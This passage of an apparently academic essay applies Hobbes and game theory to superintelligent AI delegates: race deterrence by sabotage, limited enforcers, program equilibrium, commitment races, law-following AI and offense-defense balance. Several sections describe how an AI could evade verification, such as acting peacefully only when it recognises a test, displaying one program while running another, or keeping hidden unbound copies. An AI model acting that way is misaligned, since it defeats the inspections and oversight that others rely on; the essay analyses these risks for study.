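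Their alternative is deterrence by sabotage, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction. Rivals would start with spying and hidden sabotage, such as corrupting the data used to train the AI. If that failed, they could move to open cyberattacks and finally to bombing data centres. Hendrycks and his co-authors think protecting a project from all this is impractical. A large underground data centre, for instance, could take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one.

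They compare this to nuclear deterrence, which is stable when a victim can still retaliate, because striking first then gains little. But this threat works only if a first strike succeeds. A strike might still not start a wider war, since sabotage destroys a project rather than a country, so the victim loses much less and has less reason to retaliate. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) objects that if AI projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, rivals could threaten them only with missile attacks, which would be dangerously unstable.

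Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that the case for racing to superintelligence defeats itself. A state has reason to race only if winning would give it a decisive military advantage, but that prospect also gives its rivals reason to attack before it finishes. They call such an attack preemptive, though it would mostly be preventive in the sense used here. They think a state could race without a serious risk of war only if it could hide its progress, or if its rivals did not understand the stakes or thought they might still win. If rivals can steal the leader's research, its lead disappears. Keeping the research secret would prevent this but, in their account, would give rivals more reason to use force.

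Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, another name for an assurance game. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if only the other races. By the formula for the strike game, a state should race only if it thinks its rival is more than 89 percent likely to race, so peace would be easy to keep. Elsewhere they imagine a United States that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own AI and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not, and that considers the two outcomes equally bad. It would race, as it would if it put the chance of China building one at anything above 10 percent. So agreeing that the race is an assurance game settles very little until we know the size of the payoffs.

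Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, are less sure that a state would attack, because leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction and an attack may not destroy the rival's programme. They also find it hard to imagine nuclear powers going to war over research that looks harmless. But they note that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become much more likely if a rival's AI were visibly and rapidly improving itself.

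The first doubt offers little reassurance about delegates, because they would be unlikely to regard superintelligence as science fiction. The second might apply more strongly to them, because delegates that could run in many places would be harder to destroy than a few large data centres.

Winning the race would not end the danger either. Rendall and his co-authors warn that an American monopoly could empower dictators at home. Katzke and Futerman explain that the few people in charge of the AI would have a decisive advantage over their own country as well as others, which would make a coup much easier. A delegate coalition that took power on behalf of its members could have the same problem if whoever directed its combined strength no longer needed the members.

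### Limited and divided enforcers

Hobbes thought the obvious compromise, an enforcer that answers to someone else, was unstable. In chapter 18 he argues that the main powers of government are useless when separated. A judge without soldiers cannot carry out his rulings, and a commander without the power to raise money cannot pay his soldiers. He blames the English civil war on the belief that these powers were divided among the King, the Lords and the Commons. In chapter 29 he says that "powers divided mutually destroy each other", and he compares a mixed government to a man with another man growing out of his side.

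He is right that division can cause paralysis, but a single ruler can fail too, and the risks of abuse and inaction have to be weighed together. Suppose any enforcing body has a 10 percent chance of abusing its power and a 10 percent chance of failing to act when it should. The table compares one body with three that fail independently.

| Arrangement | Chance of abuse | Chance of failing to act |
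|---|---|---|
| One body decides | 10% | 10% |
| All three must agree | 0.1% | 27.1% |
| Two of three must agree | 2.8% | 2.8% |

Hobbes's objection to the second arrangement is fair, but the third is better than a single ruler on both counts, provided its three bodies are independent. If they ran on copies of one AI model, they might all make the same mistake, and dividing power between them would achieve nothing.

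A limited enforcer must also be strong enough to defeat small gangs but weak enough for a large group of delegates to remove. Suppose there are 1,000 delegates of equal strength, and the enforcer is as strong as 100 of them. It can defeat any gang of 50, but 200 delegates acting together could remove it. Hampton thought Hobbes's argument could support only this kind of conditional rule, which is an advantage here. It also makes the enforcer's promises somewhat credible, since those who rely on them can punish a breach. The delegates would still have to agree that a breach had occurred, and each would prefer others to act first.

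Katzke and Futerman doubt that any institution could keep a superintelligence within bounds, because it would be so much more powerful than the people trying to restrain it. This is a serious objection to a single superintelligent AI governing human beings, but it is weaker in a society of delegates, where the enforcer's subjects are also superintelligent and so better able to restrain it.

The enforcer would become frightening again if it grew stronger. In the example, a single tenfold upgrade would make it as strong as all 1,000 delegates combined. Goldstein's proposed cap on AI capabilities would therefore have to apply to the enforcer too, and delegates would need a way to check that it complied.

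The same worry arises when delegates set up the enforcer. A limited enforcer gives outsiders much less reason to strike than a sovereign does, provided they believe it will stay limited. To convince them, the delegates would have to prove that they could not later remove the limits. If they could prove that, they might also be able to prove that they could not remove limits on themselves, and they would then have less need of an enforcer.

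## The claim that delegates could bind themselves without a sovereign

Delegates might be able to bind themselves to keep the peace without a sovereign, because a delegate is software and could show its neighbours the program that decides when it uses force. If they could check that this program actually controlled the delegate, they would have a reason to trust its promise. Hobbes wrote in chapter 17 of *Leviathan* that "covenants, without the sword, are but words," which was a reasonable view of people, who cannot read one another's minds and can always change their own.

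### A promise that another program can read

*Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004) describes a game in which each player submits a computer program to choose actions for them, and each program can read the text of the others before it decides. A program equilibrium is a set of programs such that no player could do better by submitting a different one while the others kept theirs. The idea relies on the fact that a program is both a set of instructions and a file that other programs can read.

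Suppose two delegates in the strike game both submit a program that waits if the other program is identical to it and strikes otherwise. Each program compares the two texts, finds that they match, and waits. Each delegate then gets 10, the value of peace in the first example of the game. The table shows what one delegate gets if the other keeps the matching program.

| Program it submits | What happens | Its result |
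|---|---|---|
| The matching program | Both wait | 10 |
| Always strike | Both strike | −60 |
| Always wait | It waits and the other strikes | −100 |

Submitting any other program also leads the other side to strike, so neither delegate gains by deviating. Neither can get the 8 that comes from striking a party that waits, because the matching program waits only when it faces an identical program. The size of that payoff therefore doesn't affect the outcome. Raising it from 8 to 12 would turn the original game into a prisoner's dilemma, but two matching programs would still keep the peace. Even Fearon's gunslingers, who would each shoot a man they knew to be harmless, could live side by side if they were able to submit such programs.

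The program also removes the fear of being attacked while waiting. It waits only when facing an exact copy of itself, which will also wait, so its worst result is −60 rather than −100.

Mutual attack is also an equilibrium, because if both delegates submit a program that always strikes, neither can do better by changing its program alone. Tennenholtz proved more generally that program equilibria can produce any outcome the players could reach by choosing their actions independently, including at random, provided that each player gets at least as much as the others could hold it down to by punishing it.

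In the strike game, a delegate can hold its neighbour's payoff down to −60 by striking. Suppose one delegate is an aggressor that gets 12 from a successful attack. Both delegates could submit a program under which the aggressor strikes with a 40 percent chance, its neighbour always waits, and each strikes if the other's program changes. The neighbour expects −34, which is terrible but better than −60, so it has no reason to deviate. The power to bind oneself can therefore keep a victim from resisting as well as keep the peace.

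### Programs that need not match

Exact matching is too brittle to rely on. In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld explained that an extra space in one program would be enough to break the match. So would stating the same rule in reverse order, as "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate." *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues 2014) compared a population of such programs to "an all-out war between incompatible cliques." Delegates that relied on exact matching could end up in an actual war. If 1,000 of them used ten versions of the matching program in equal numbers, about 90 percent of pairs would fight, even if every delegate preferred peace.

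Barasz and colleagues proposed FairBot, a program that responds to what the other program will do rather than how it is written. In the strike game, FairBot would search for a mathematical proof that the other program will wait against it. If it finds one, it waits. Otherwise, it strikes. As long as its system of logic proves only true statements, FairBot will never wait while the other program strikes.

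It is less obvious what two FairBots do when they meet. Each waits only if it can prove that the other will wait, which depends on what the other can prove about the first, and so on without end. A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 solves this. Let A be the statement that the first program waits and B the statement that the second waits, and write □A for "there is a proof of A". The way the programs are written guarantees that

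□A → B and □B → A.

So if there is a proof that both wait, both do wait:

□(A and B) → (A and B).

According to Löb's theorem, if a system of arithmetic can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, then it can prove the statement itself. A proof that both programs wait therefore exists. If both search long enough, they find it and wait. The argument holds even if the programs have different text or are written in different programming languages.

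FairBot also waits when it faces a program that always waits. In a prisoner's dilemma it would gain more by striking, so Barasz and colleagues designed PrudentBot to do so. PrudentBot waits only if it can prove both that the other program will wait when facing it and that the other program would strike a program that always strikes. A program that always waits fails the second test, so PrudentBot strikes it. A security-seeker prefers peace to a successful attack, so it has no use for PrudentBot, but a principal who wanted his neighbour's land might prefer PrudentBot to FairBot.

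Suspicion can cause an attack among these programs too. A suspicious program strikes unless it can prove that the other will wait, while a trusting one waits unless it can prove that the other will strike. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that when the two meet, the suspicious program strikes and the trusting one waits, so the trusting delegate loses 100. Each program is the other with the two actions exchanged, so in a logic that treats the actions alike they must do opposite things. The suspicious program never waits for one that strikes it, so it must be the one that strikes. Given a long enough search, two suspicious programs both wait, as two FairBots do. Exchanging the actions again shows that two trusting programs both strike, because each finds a proof that the other will.

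A delegate would probably be a very large neural network, and Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, point out that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about what such a network will do. A delegate could instead run the other delegate's program to see what it does. Two programs that each run the other would never finish, so Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, gave his program a small chance of cooperating without running the other. Otherwise, it does whatever the other program does against it.

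If each program had a 5 percent chance of waiting without running a simulation, two such programs would run an average of 19 nested simulations before one waited. The rest would copy it, so both programs would wait. The program would lose little against a delegate that always struck. The delegate would catch it waiting one time in 20, and its expected result would fall from −60 to −62. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (2022) shows that simulation-based programs can also keep the peace with proof-based ones.

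With more than two parties, the process may never end. If each program simulates two others, the number of simulations nearly doubles at every step. Cooper and his co-authors solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers, so that they stop at the same depth. The programs can then reach almost every outcome covered by Tennenholtz's theorem, but without the shared sequence they can't reach all of them. Delegates would therefore need a public source of random numbers that none of them could manipulate. To simulate a rival, a delegate would also need a complete copy of it and at least as much computing power as the rival uses to decide.

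A delegate could also read its neighbour's program and make an informed guess about what it will do. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters for this purpose. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave language models 239 programs for playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. With comments removed and class names disguised, the best model, o4-mini, was right 88 percent of the time. But in the first example of the strike game, a 5 percent chance of attack was enough to justify striking, so a reader that was wrong about 12 percent of the peaceful-looking programs would not be good enough. Newer models would presumably do better, but these were short programs that nobody had written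 to fool a reader, and a hostile delegate would have good reason to write one that did.

### What binding would make possible

If delegates could overcome these difficulties, they could also cooperate on matters other than avoiding attacks. Some writers on AI argue that people often fail to cooperate because they cannot enforce a deal, even when they could easily agree on one. Companies spend heavily on supervising staff, for example, because a promise to work hard is difficult to enforce. AI systems that could enforce agreements at little cost would avoid much of this waste.

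The same ability could let delegates avoid some wars. Suppose two delegates dispute a piece of land, and both know that the stronger would win a war four times out of five. They could draw lots at the same odds and spare themselves the damage. But the stronger delegate could lose the draw and fight anyway, which would raise the weaker one's overall chance of losing the land from 80 to 96 percent. The weaker delegate therefore has little reason to accept an unenforced draw. If both ran programs that bound them to the result, the weaker one could safely agree.

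Binding would also reduce the fear of what a neighbour may do once it is stronger. Powell's rising state cannot credibly promise restraint because it will later have reason to ask for more. A delegate could change its own program so that it would not ask for more even when it could.

### Checking the promise

All this assumes that each delegate knows which program the other will run. Tennenholtz's players give their programs to a shared computer, which runs them. He acknowledges that one may view this computer as a mediator, although it needs no authority to carry out the actions the programs choose. Delegates running on their own machines would have no such mediator, and one could display a peaceful program while running another.

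Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players can change what their programs do without the other noticing, and neither picks its program at random, the only stable outcomes are those of the original game. The programs therefore achieve nothing. Two security-seekers could still keep the peace, but they would be as vulnerable to fear as before, and two aggressors would fight.

Tests alone do not solve the problem, because a delegate that can recognise a test may wait in every test and strike when the situation is real. Duclaux and colleagues note that testing deters misconduct only if the program cannot tell the real encounter from a test.

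Partial knowledge can be enough, though. Duclaux and colleagues tested eight simple programs in the prisoner's dilemma, giving each an imperfect signal of which program it faced. A program cooperated if, given its signal, the other was likely enough to be one it would cooperate with. In one version, with a threshold of 80 percent, no equilibrium was fully cooperative when the signal removed 47 percent of the uncertainty about the other program. At 48 percent, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared, and every simulated population reached it.

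More cautious programs needed more information, and those that required certainty needed the exact identity of the program they faced. A delegate with the payoffs in the first example of the strike game should wait only if it is about 95 percent sure that the other will wait, so it would need a great deal of information about the other, though possibly not its exact program.

A delegate would also need to know that the other side had no hidden copies. It is easier for a delegate to prove that it has a certain program than that it has nothing else, since it might bind itself in full view while an unbound copy waited in another building. Suppose a delegate thinks there is a 30 percent chance that its neighbour has a hidden copy that will certainly strike. If an inspection that would find such a copy 90 percent of the time finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4 percent, just low enough for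 the delegate to wait. If the inspection would find a copy only 80 percent of the time, the chance falls to about 8 percent, and the delegate should strike.

Inspection also creates dangers, because a neighbour that has read all of a delegate's code may know its principal's secrets and the best way to attack the delegate. If this raised a delegate's loss when caught waiting from 100 to 140, the level of suspicion that justifies a strike would fall from about 5 percent to 2.4 percent. A delegate would do better to reveal only the part of its code that controls its use of force, but then it would have to prove that no other part could bypass that one. Specialised chips could report which program they are running, with a signature that outsiders can check, but the delegates would then have to trust whoever made the chips.

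A delegate's commitment also depends on whether its principal can override its program. If he can, the delegate's promise is no more reliable than his own, which Hobbes thought others couldn't rely on without a sovereign to enforce it. If he can't, he may be stuck with a mistake. A compromise would let him cancel the commitment after 30 days' public notice. His neighbours would not have to fear a surprise, but some might attack during the 30 days. Even a principal who could never override his delegate might buy another one that isn't bound by the commitment.

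In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider a similar problem among states, which is how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not use a very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They give two reasons an ordinary assurance may fail. The first, which they call the power shift problem, is that a penalty that matters today may be trivial compared with what the country could gain once it has the AI. The second, the type shift problem, is that the country's intentions may change, perhaps because power changes them. An aggressive country could also imitate a restrained one until it was strong enough to attack.

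A delegate's upgrade could cause both problems at once, since the new version might be much stronger and have different goals. A commitment would have to bind the next version too, so neighbours would need to check the upgrade before it took effect. Patell and Guest's strongest remedy is a "foreclosure guarantee", an action that makes a later attack very difficult or impossible. A delegate might do this by giving up weapons or the ability to copy itself, which neighbours could check more easily than its motives.

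Patell and Guest think credible commitment is difficult if rivals are certain that one side will gain overwhelming power, but more feasible if they are unsure. A rival that is only moderately afraid may need only a little reassurance, so restraint can prevent an attack without being provable. The same is true in the strike game, where a fairly poor inspection would be enough if the first-strike advantage were small.

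### Threats and the race to commit first

A party that can bind itself to keep the peace can also bind itself to carry out a threat. Hammond and colleagues warned of this in a 2025 report for the Cooperative AI Foundation, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. They added that the advantage of committing first could set off a race to do so.

Suppose two delegates are bargaining over something worth 100. If neither commits in advance, they split it equally. If one commits to fight unless it gets 70, the other's best reply is to accept 30, because fighting would leave each with 20. If both make that commitment at once, they fight. Committing therefore gains a delegate 20 if the other holds back and loses it 10 if the other also commits, so a delegate does better to commit if it thinks the other is less than two-thirds likely to do so. If each commits with exactly that probability, neither can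 do better by changing its own, and they fight in 44 percent of such disputes. They fight because each wanted to be first to put its demand beyond negotiation, not because either feared the other's intentions.

A delegate can try to avoid this with a conditional commitment, for example to accept an equal split from anyone who also accepts one and to fight anyone who demands more. Two delegates with that commitment would split everything equally. But a delegate that has not yet committed could still give in to a neighbour that has, which gives the neighbour a reason to commit before the delegate has finished thinking. The delegate might then refuse to look at its neighbour's commitments, hoping to show that early demands cannot influence it. If its neighbour does the same, both may commit to conflicting demands without knowing it.

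The order of events therefore matters. Program equilibrium assumes that the programs are already in place and visible when the parties choose their actions. A more realistic model would also cover the earlier period, when each delegate decides what to commit to, what to find out first and whether to wait until it can make better commitments. Even perfectly reliable commitments can lead to war if the parties make them in this period without coordinating. Delegates could reduce this danger by agreeing on a standard for fair division early, but they might first have to bargain over the standard.

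### Delegates built to obey the law

Developers could avoid many of these negotiations by building restraint into every delegate from the start. Cullen O'Keefe and other legal scholars have proposed law-following AI, agents that refuse to break the law even when their principals tell them to. This would make the outermost layer of Krier's scheme part of the delegate. A neighbour would not have to judge each principal's character if it knew that no delegate would carry out an unlawful attack.

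The law would have to be clear about self-defence. Legal systems commonly allow force against an imminent attack, so two law-following delegates might still frighten each other into striking. A rule against preventive attack would be easier to apply and would rule out much of what Hobbes called anticipation. Banning preemption as well would completely stop fear from spreading among delegates that followed the rule, but would leave them exposed to any that did not.

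How exposed law-following delegates are depends on how many others ignore the law. Suppose 2 percent of delegates ignore it and always strike. With the payoffs in the first example, a law-following delegate that always waited would expect 7.8, and one that always struck would expect about 6.6. The security-seeker's principal would therefore be content with a law-following delegate. But a principal who gained 12 from a successful attack would expect about 10.6 from an unlawful delegate, so he would have a reason to find one, and somebody would have to prevent him from getting it.

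Hobbes would object that the proposal still assumes a sovereign. In chapter 13 of *Leviathan* he says that where there is no common power, there is no law. Delegates could follow an existing legal code without anyone enforcing it against them, but somebody would still have to change it and settle its meaning. If every delegate obeyed whatever the legislature passed, a faction that seized the legislature would control them all without having to fight them.

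### Delegates that reason alike

Restraint might also arise without anyone planning it if a few companies supplied the models behind most delegates, since many delegates would then be near-copies of one another. Oesterheld pointed out to Filan that people seldom face an opponent very like themselves, but copies of a computer program do so all the time.

Barasz and colleagues trace the argument for cooperation between such parties to the 1960s. If two equally rational players face the same problem, they should reach the same answer, so each should choose as if it were choosing for both.

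In the strike game, suppose a delegate thinks there is a probability s that its neighbour will make the same choice it does. Waiting is then worth 10s − 100(1 − s), and striking is worth 8(1 − s) − 60s. Waiting is better when s is above about 61 percent, so the delegates need not be nearly identical. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) examines a related case, in which programs decide whether to cooperate after seeing only how similar they are.

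The calculation treats a delegate's own choice as evidence of what its neighbour will do. Many philosophers reject this, because the choice does not cause the neighbour to do anything. On their view, a delegate should estimate the chance that its neighbour will strike before deciding whether to wait. Similarity could still help with the estimate, because a delegate knows a good deal about how its own model reasons. But similarity is not enough to predict the outcome of an assurance game, where two identical delegates could correctly expect peace and both wait, or correctly expect an attack and both strike.

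Delegates running the same model would still have different principals, instructions and information. One might be acting for a man with a grudge, and another delegate would learn little about that from knowing that they share a model. A hostile delegate would also have a reason to pretend to run the same model. Knowing that two delegates share a model is therefore most useful if each can also check that the other's principal cannot instruct it to attack. Another drawback is that delegates sharing a model share its flaws.

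### Whether the certifier is the sovereign

Most of these arrangements rely on someone other than the delegates. A developer trains them to obey the law, a chip maker vouches for the software they run, or an inspector certifies that they have no hidden copies. Some of these parties would be closer to being a sovereign than others.

A developer that could send updates to most of the delegates would be very close to being a sovereign. It could turn them off or tell them to attack a particular person, and no delegate could resist because the update would change the delegate's goals. Hobbes left subjects the right to resist a sovereign that tried to kill them, which these delegates would lack. If courts could stop the developer in practice, it would be a powerful but limited enforcer.

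A developer that could no longer change its delegates after releasing them would be more like someone who writes a constitution and then leaves. Its choices would still shape everyone's life, but it could not use the delegates to punish its enemies. Nobody could correct its mistakes, though, so a flawed rule would stay in every delegate until the principals agreed to replace them.

A certifier could have power over delegates even if it had no weapons. If delegates hold off from attacking certified neighbours but strike uncertified ones, the certifier could make all of a delegate's neighbours attack it by withdrawing that delegate's certificate. Having several independent certifiers would reduce this power, particularly if a delegate lost its protection only when most of them agreed. The power would also be reduced if delegates responded to a missing certificate by keeping their distance instead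 of attacking.

The best protection against such a body would be a proof that every delegate could check for itself. Delegates would then not have to take a certifier's word, as they do for a test result or a training record. If no one can prove useful facts about large neural networks, delegates may avoid having a ruler over their disputes but still depend on whoever tells them which neighbours are safe.

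Even with such proofs, somebody might have to use force to stop people from building delegates that refused to bind themselves. An existing state could do this without being stronger than a superintelligence if it acted before a delegate was finished, because it would be dealing only with people and data centres. Courts could also hold the state to account. If the state missed a delegate, it would have to deal with the finished system, which it might not be strong enough to stop.

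## Whether delegates are equally vulnerable and striking first pays

Whether delegates would need an enforcer, and how strong it would have to be, depends on what they could do to each other. If every delegate could destroy every other, they would be equals in Hobbes's sense. That alone would not make them attack, because they might still gain nothing by striking first.

### Unequal computing power

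Human bodies differ so little that Hobbes, in *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, could assume the weakest person can kill the strongest by stealth or alliance. Delegates might differ far more, since one running in a company's data centre could have thousands of times the computing power of one on a home computer. This is partly why Kulveit expects individuals' representatives to lose to those of companies and states.

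A weak delegate's best hope would be to find a flaw in the strong one's software that the strong one had missed. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) gives a simple model of this kind of attack. In the model, a system has a fixed number of flaws. The defender repairs the flaws it finds, and the attacker can use any it finds that the defender has missed. If the two search independently, the expected number of flaws the attacker can use is the number it finds multiplied by the share of all flaws that the defender has missed.

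Suppose two delegates run the same software, which has 100 flaws. The strong one finds 90 of them and the weak one finds 10. On average, one of the weak delegate's 10 will be a flaw that the strong one missed, and the chance that it has at least one is about two in three. So a delegate with a ninth of its rival's ability to search may still find a way in, much as Hobbes supposed. If the strong delegate finds 99 flaws, the weak one's chance falls to 10 percent, but ten weak delegates searching separately would have a 65 percent chance between them. If the strong delegate finds all 100, neither stealth nor alliance works. The strong delegate's safety therefore depends less on the size of its lead than on whether it has found nearly every flaw.

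A leader that reached this point could still enter the weak delegate's system through any of 90 flaws. The likely result would be domination rather than a war of equals. The other delegates might foresee this and attack while they still could, so the period just before the leader reached this point would be dangerous.

Hobbes also discusses domination, in *Of Dominion Paternal, and Despotical*. A defeated person promises to obey the victor in return for his life and bodily liberty, and this promise, rather than the victory, gives the victor the right to rule. The promise binds him even though he made it out of fear. Hobbes argues that people who choose a sovereign also act from fear, so if fear cancelled promises, no subject would have to obey. The conqueror gains the same rights as a chosen sovereign, and his subjects cannot accuse him of injury.

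Hobbes makes an exception for captives. A man whom the victor keeps in chains has promised nothing, so he may justly break out and kill his captor. By that standard, a delegate that surrendered and kept its own program would owe obedience, but one that the victor rewrote so that it could not disobey would be more like the man in chains, with no chance of escape. The victor also doesn't have to accept a surrender, and someone who yields without being promised his life keeps it only as long as the victor sees fit.

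In *Of Common-Wealth*, Hobbes goes further and argues that people need a covenant only because none of them can rule the rest by force. If one man had irresistible power, he says, there would be no reason why he should not rule and defend everyone at his own discretion. Hobbes was explaining God's right to rule, but a delegate that nobody could harm and that could enter everyone else's systems would nearly fit the description. The other delegates would already have a sovereign and would not have to decide whether to create one.

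### Backups and the principal's body

If no delegate gets that far ahead, each may still be able to break into the others. Destroying a delegate is harder than breaking into it, because the delegate can keep copies in many places. If an attacker has a 90 percent chance of finding each backup, independently of the rest, it has a 35 percent chance of destroying all of them if there are 10 (0.9 to the tenth power), and a 0.5 percent chance if there are 50. A delegate with enough storage could make itself very hard to destroy.

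The copies would not be independent if they all ran the same software, because one flaw might let an attacker reach all of them. If the attacker has a 30 percent chance of knowing such a flaw, it has about the same chance of being able to destroy all 50 copies, and adding another 50 would hardly help. The delegate would do better to run some backups on different software or keep a few disconnected. Copies can also be stolen. If each has a 1 percent chance of falling intact into a rival's hands, the rival has about a 40 percent chance of getting at least one of the 50 to study. A backup also needs machines and electricity to run, so a delegate might survive as a file without being able to defend anyone.

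*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis 1978), a study of how states that all want peace can still threaten one another, makes the same point as Bull, that states are harder to kill than people. It quotes Adam Smith's remark that "there is a great deal of ruin in a nation." A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does before deciding. A delegate with many backups could also wait if only its own survival were at stake, but perhaps not if its principal's were too, because the principal has only one body.

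Shielding one person from a determined attacker could be very difficult. Garfinkel and Dafoe discuss a model of missiles fired at a ship, in which the defender divides its interceptors evenly among the missiles. If it sends two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor works 90 percent of the time, one missile in 100 gets through. An attacker that fires 10 missiles then has about a 10 percent chance of landing at least one. If both sides use ten times as many weapons, the chance rises to 63 percent.

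Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that a ship could surround itself with a wall of interceptors, because the interceptors would get in each other's way. They think defensive drones might do better, since a drone can hover in one place and stop several attackers in turn. A principal could also live underground, but he would give up much of what peace was supposed to protect.

### How much fear would move a loyal delegate

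If a delegate put its principal's life above everything else, L, the loss from being struck while waiting, would include the chance that the principal dies, and no gain in property or trade could make up for that. In the first example of the strike game, V − A was 2 and L − C was 40, so a 5 percent chance of attack was enough to justify a strike. If the principal's life is worth 1,000,000 on the same scale, and striking rather than waiting reduces his chance of dying in a war by 20 percentage points, L − C rises to about 200,000. By the threshold formula, the delegate should then strike if it sees a 1 in 100,000 chance of an attack.

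This result would be alarming if it held in general, but it assumes that attacking a peaceful neighbour puts the principal in no danger. If the neighbour can hit back, a needless strike may also get the principal killed, so V − A becomes very large too.

In a simpler version of the game, a delegate can strike before its neighbour acts. Its principal is safe if the strike destroys every copy of the neighbouring delegate, but any copy it misses will attack him, and that attack is as dangerous as one the neighbour had planned all along. If the delegate waits, its principal is in danger only if the neighbour was going to attack. So a delegate that cares only about its principal's survival should strike when the chance of an attack is greater than the chance of missing a copy. The table uses the same 0.9 probability of finding each copy.

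| Copies the neighbour keeps | Chance that a strike destroys them all | Chance of attack that would justify a strike |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 10% |
| 10 | 35% | 65% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 99.5% |

If delegates are hard to destroy and principals are easy to kill, peace may be fairly stable, though every principal lives under a permanent threat. This is nuclear deterrence on a small scale. Jervis observes that although no defence against nuclear weapons is possible, the effect is much the same as if defence had the advantage.

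This kind of deterrence depends on the surviving copy's willingness to hit back. If the attacker has already killed the copy's principal, revenge cannot help him, and a delegate whose only purpose was to keep him alive would have no reason to retaliate. A neighbour that knew this could attack without risk, so the slightest fear would justify an attack. To prevent that, the principal would have to order the retaliation in advance and make sure others knew about the order.

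Deterrence can also make measures that would save lives look threatening. Jervis explains that a nuclear power able to protect its own cities could attack its rivals without fear of retaliation. Neighbours might similarly see a principal's new bunker as preparation for war, and they would have even more reason to worry if his delegate started looking for their backups.

### Attack, defence and telling them apart

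Jervis distinguishes two senses in which attack can have the advantage. One is that it costs more than a dollar of defence to offset a dollar spent on attack. The other is that a party does better to strike with the forces it already has than to absorb a blow. The cost of defence mainly affects arms races, while the gain from striking affects whether a crisis turns into a war. The two advantages don't always occur together. Nuclear missiles, for example, are very hard to defend against but, under deterrence, give little reason to strike first.

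The gain from striking first depends heavily on where the weapons are vulnerable. A missile that an enemy can destroy on the ground has to be launched before the enemy attacks, but there is no such hurry to launch one that the enemy can shoot down only in flight. A delegate that controlled its defences from one building would be vulnerable in the same way as the missile on the ground, and it could remove much of the danger by spreading control across several sites.

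Jervis also asks whether a party can arm itself for defence without being able to attack. This question and the question of whether attack or defence has the advantage together give four possible worlds.

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Preparations for attack and defence look the same | Doubly dangerous: peaceful states behave like aggressors | States alarm one another, but all may still manage to be fairly safe |
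| They look different | Aggression is possible, but others get a warning | Doubly stable |

When preparations for attack look different from preparations for defence, peaceful states can recognise each other, and an aggressor has to reveal itself by building weapons suited to attack. States can also agree to ban those weapons. Jervis thinks many diplomats of the 1930s went too far in calling the distinction hopeless. The Spanish statesman Salvador de Madariaga, for example, said that whether a weapon is offensive depends on "which end of it you are looking at." But weapons that depend on surprise are almost always offensive, and fortifications cannot be used to invade another country, though they can free an aggressor's troops to attack elsewhere.

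Software makes the distinction harder to draw. When a delegate finds a flaw in its own code, it can repair it, but it has also found a way to attack any neighbour that runs the same code. The neighbours cannot tell from its search whether it intends to repair or attack. If every delegate ran different software, searching one's own code would threaten nobody. Jervis makes a similar point about missiles on submarines, which cannot destroy the other side's submarines, so each side can build as many as it likes without endangering the other's. Delegates that ran different software would also be less likely to fall to a single flaw, but they would no longer benefit when a neighbour found a flaw and told everyone who shared it.

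Limiting where delegates can attack may make them safer even when limiting their weapons does not. Under the naval agreements of 1922, Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. These terms made it harder for either country to attack the other across the ocean. A Japanese diplomat described his country's aim as "a strength insufficient for attack and adequate for defense." Delegates could agree to keep armed machines only on their principals' own land. It would be easier to check where the machines are than what their software could do.

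Delegates could also reduce what a victim loses if it waits and is attacked first. A 1970s proposal would have guaranteed white Rhodesians who emigrated a fair price for their property. Jervis argues that this would have made them more likely to stay, because nobody would have had to hurry to leave before the others. Delegates could set up a fund to rebuild whatever an attacker destroyed, which would make property owners less nervous but could not make up for the death of a principal.

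### How the balance changes as delegates improve

More capable delegates would be better at both attack and defence. Garfinkel and Dafoe set aside the advantage of striking first and ask which side gains when both invest more. Equal improvements help the attacker at first and the defender later. In the example with 100 flaws, if attacker and defender each find 10, the attacker can expect 9 that the defender has missed. If each finds 50, the attacker can expect 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to 9, and if each finds all 100, it is zero.

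They find the same pattern in a model of ground invasion. An attacker may strike at any of ten points, each side can fit at most one unit of troops at each point, and the attacker loses two soldiers for every defender it overcomes. With two units on each side, the defender has to spread its troops across all ten points, and the attacker can get 1.2 units through by concentrating on two. With five units on each side, the attacker can't get any troops through. In general, the pattern appears when a fully defended point is safe and a defender with enough resources can cover every point. A principal's house has a limited number of approaches, so a rich enough delegate might be able to guard all of them. The missile example differs because adding interceptors may never close every path.

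Two assumptions in the software model could easily fail for delegates. The model assumes that attacker and defender search for flaws independently, but similar AI systems might find the same flaws, which would help the defender. It also assumes that nobody introduces new flaws during the search. A delegate that kept upgrading itself would keep writing new code, and it would become safe only if it found flaws faster than it created them.

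The middle of this process may be the worst part. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defence has a large advantage, because they can deter attacks with few arms. When attack has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be short and small. The states do worst in between, where they need heavy arms to keep the peace and fight large wars when it fails. But it matters much less that a war is short to a principal who dies in it, so for delegates a large attack advantage could be as bad as the middle case, or worse.

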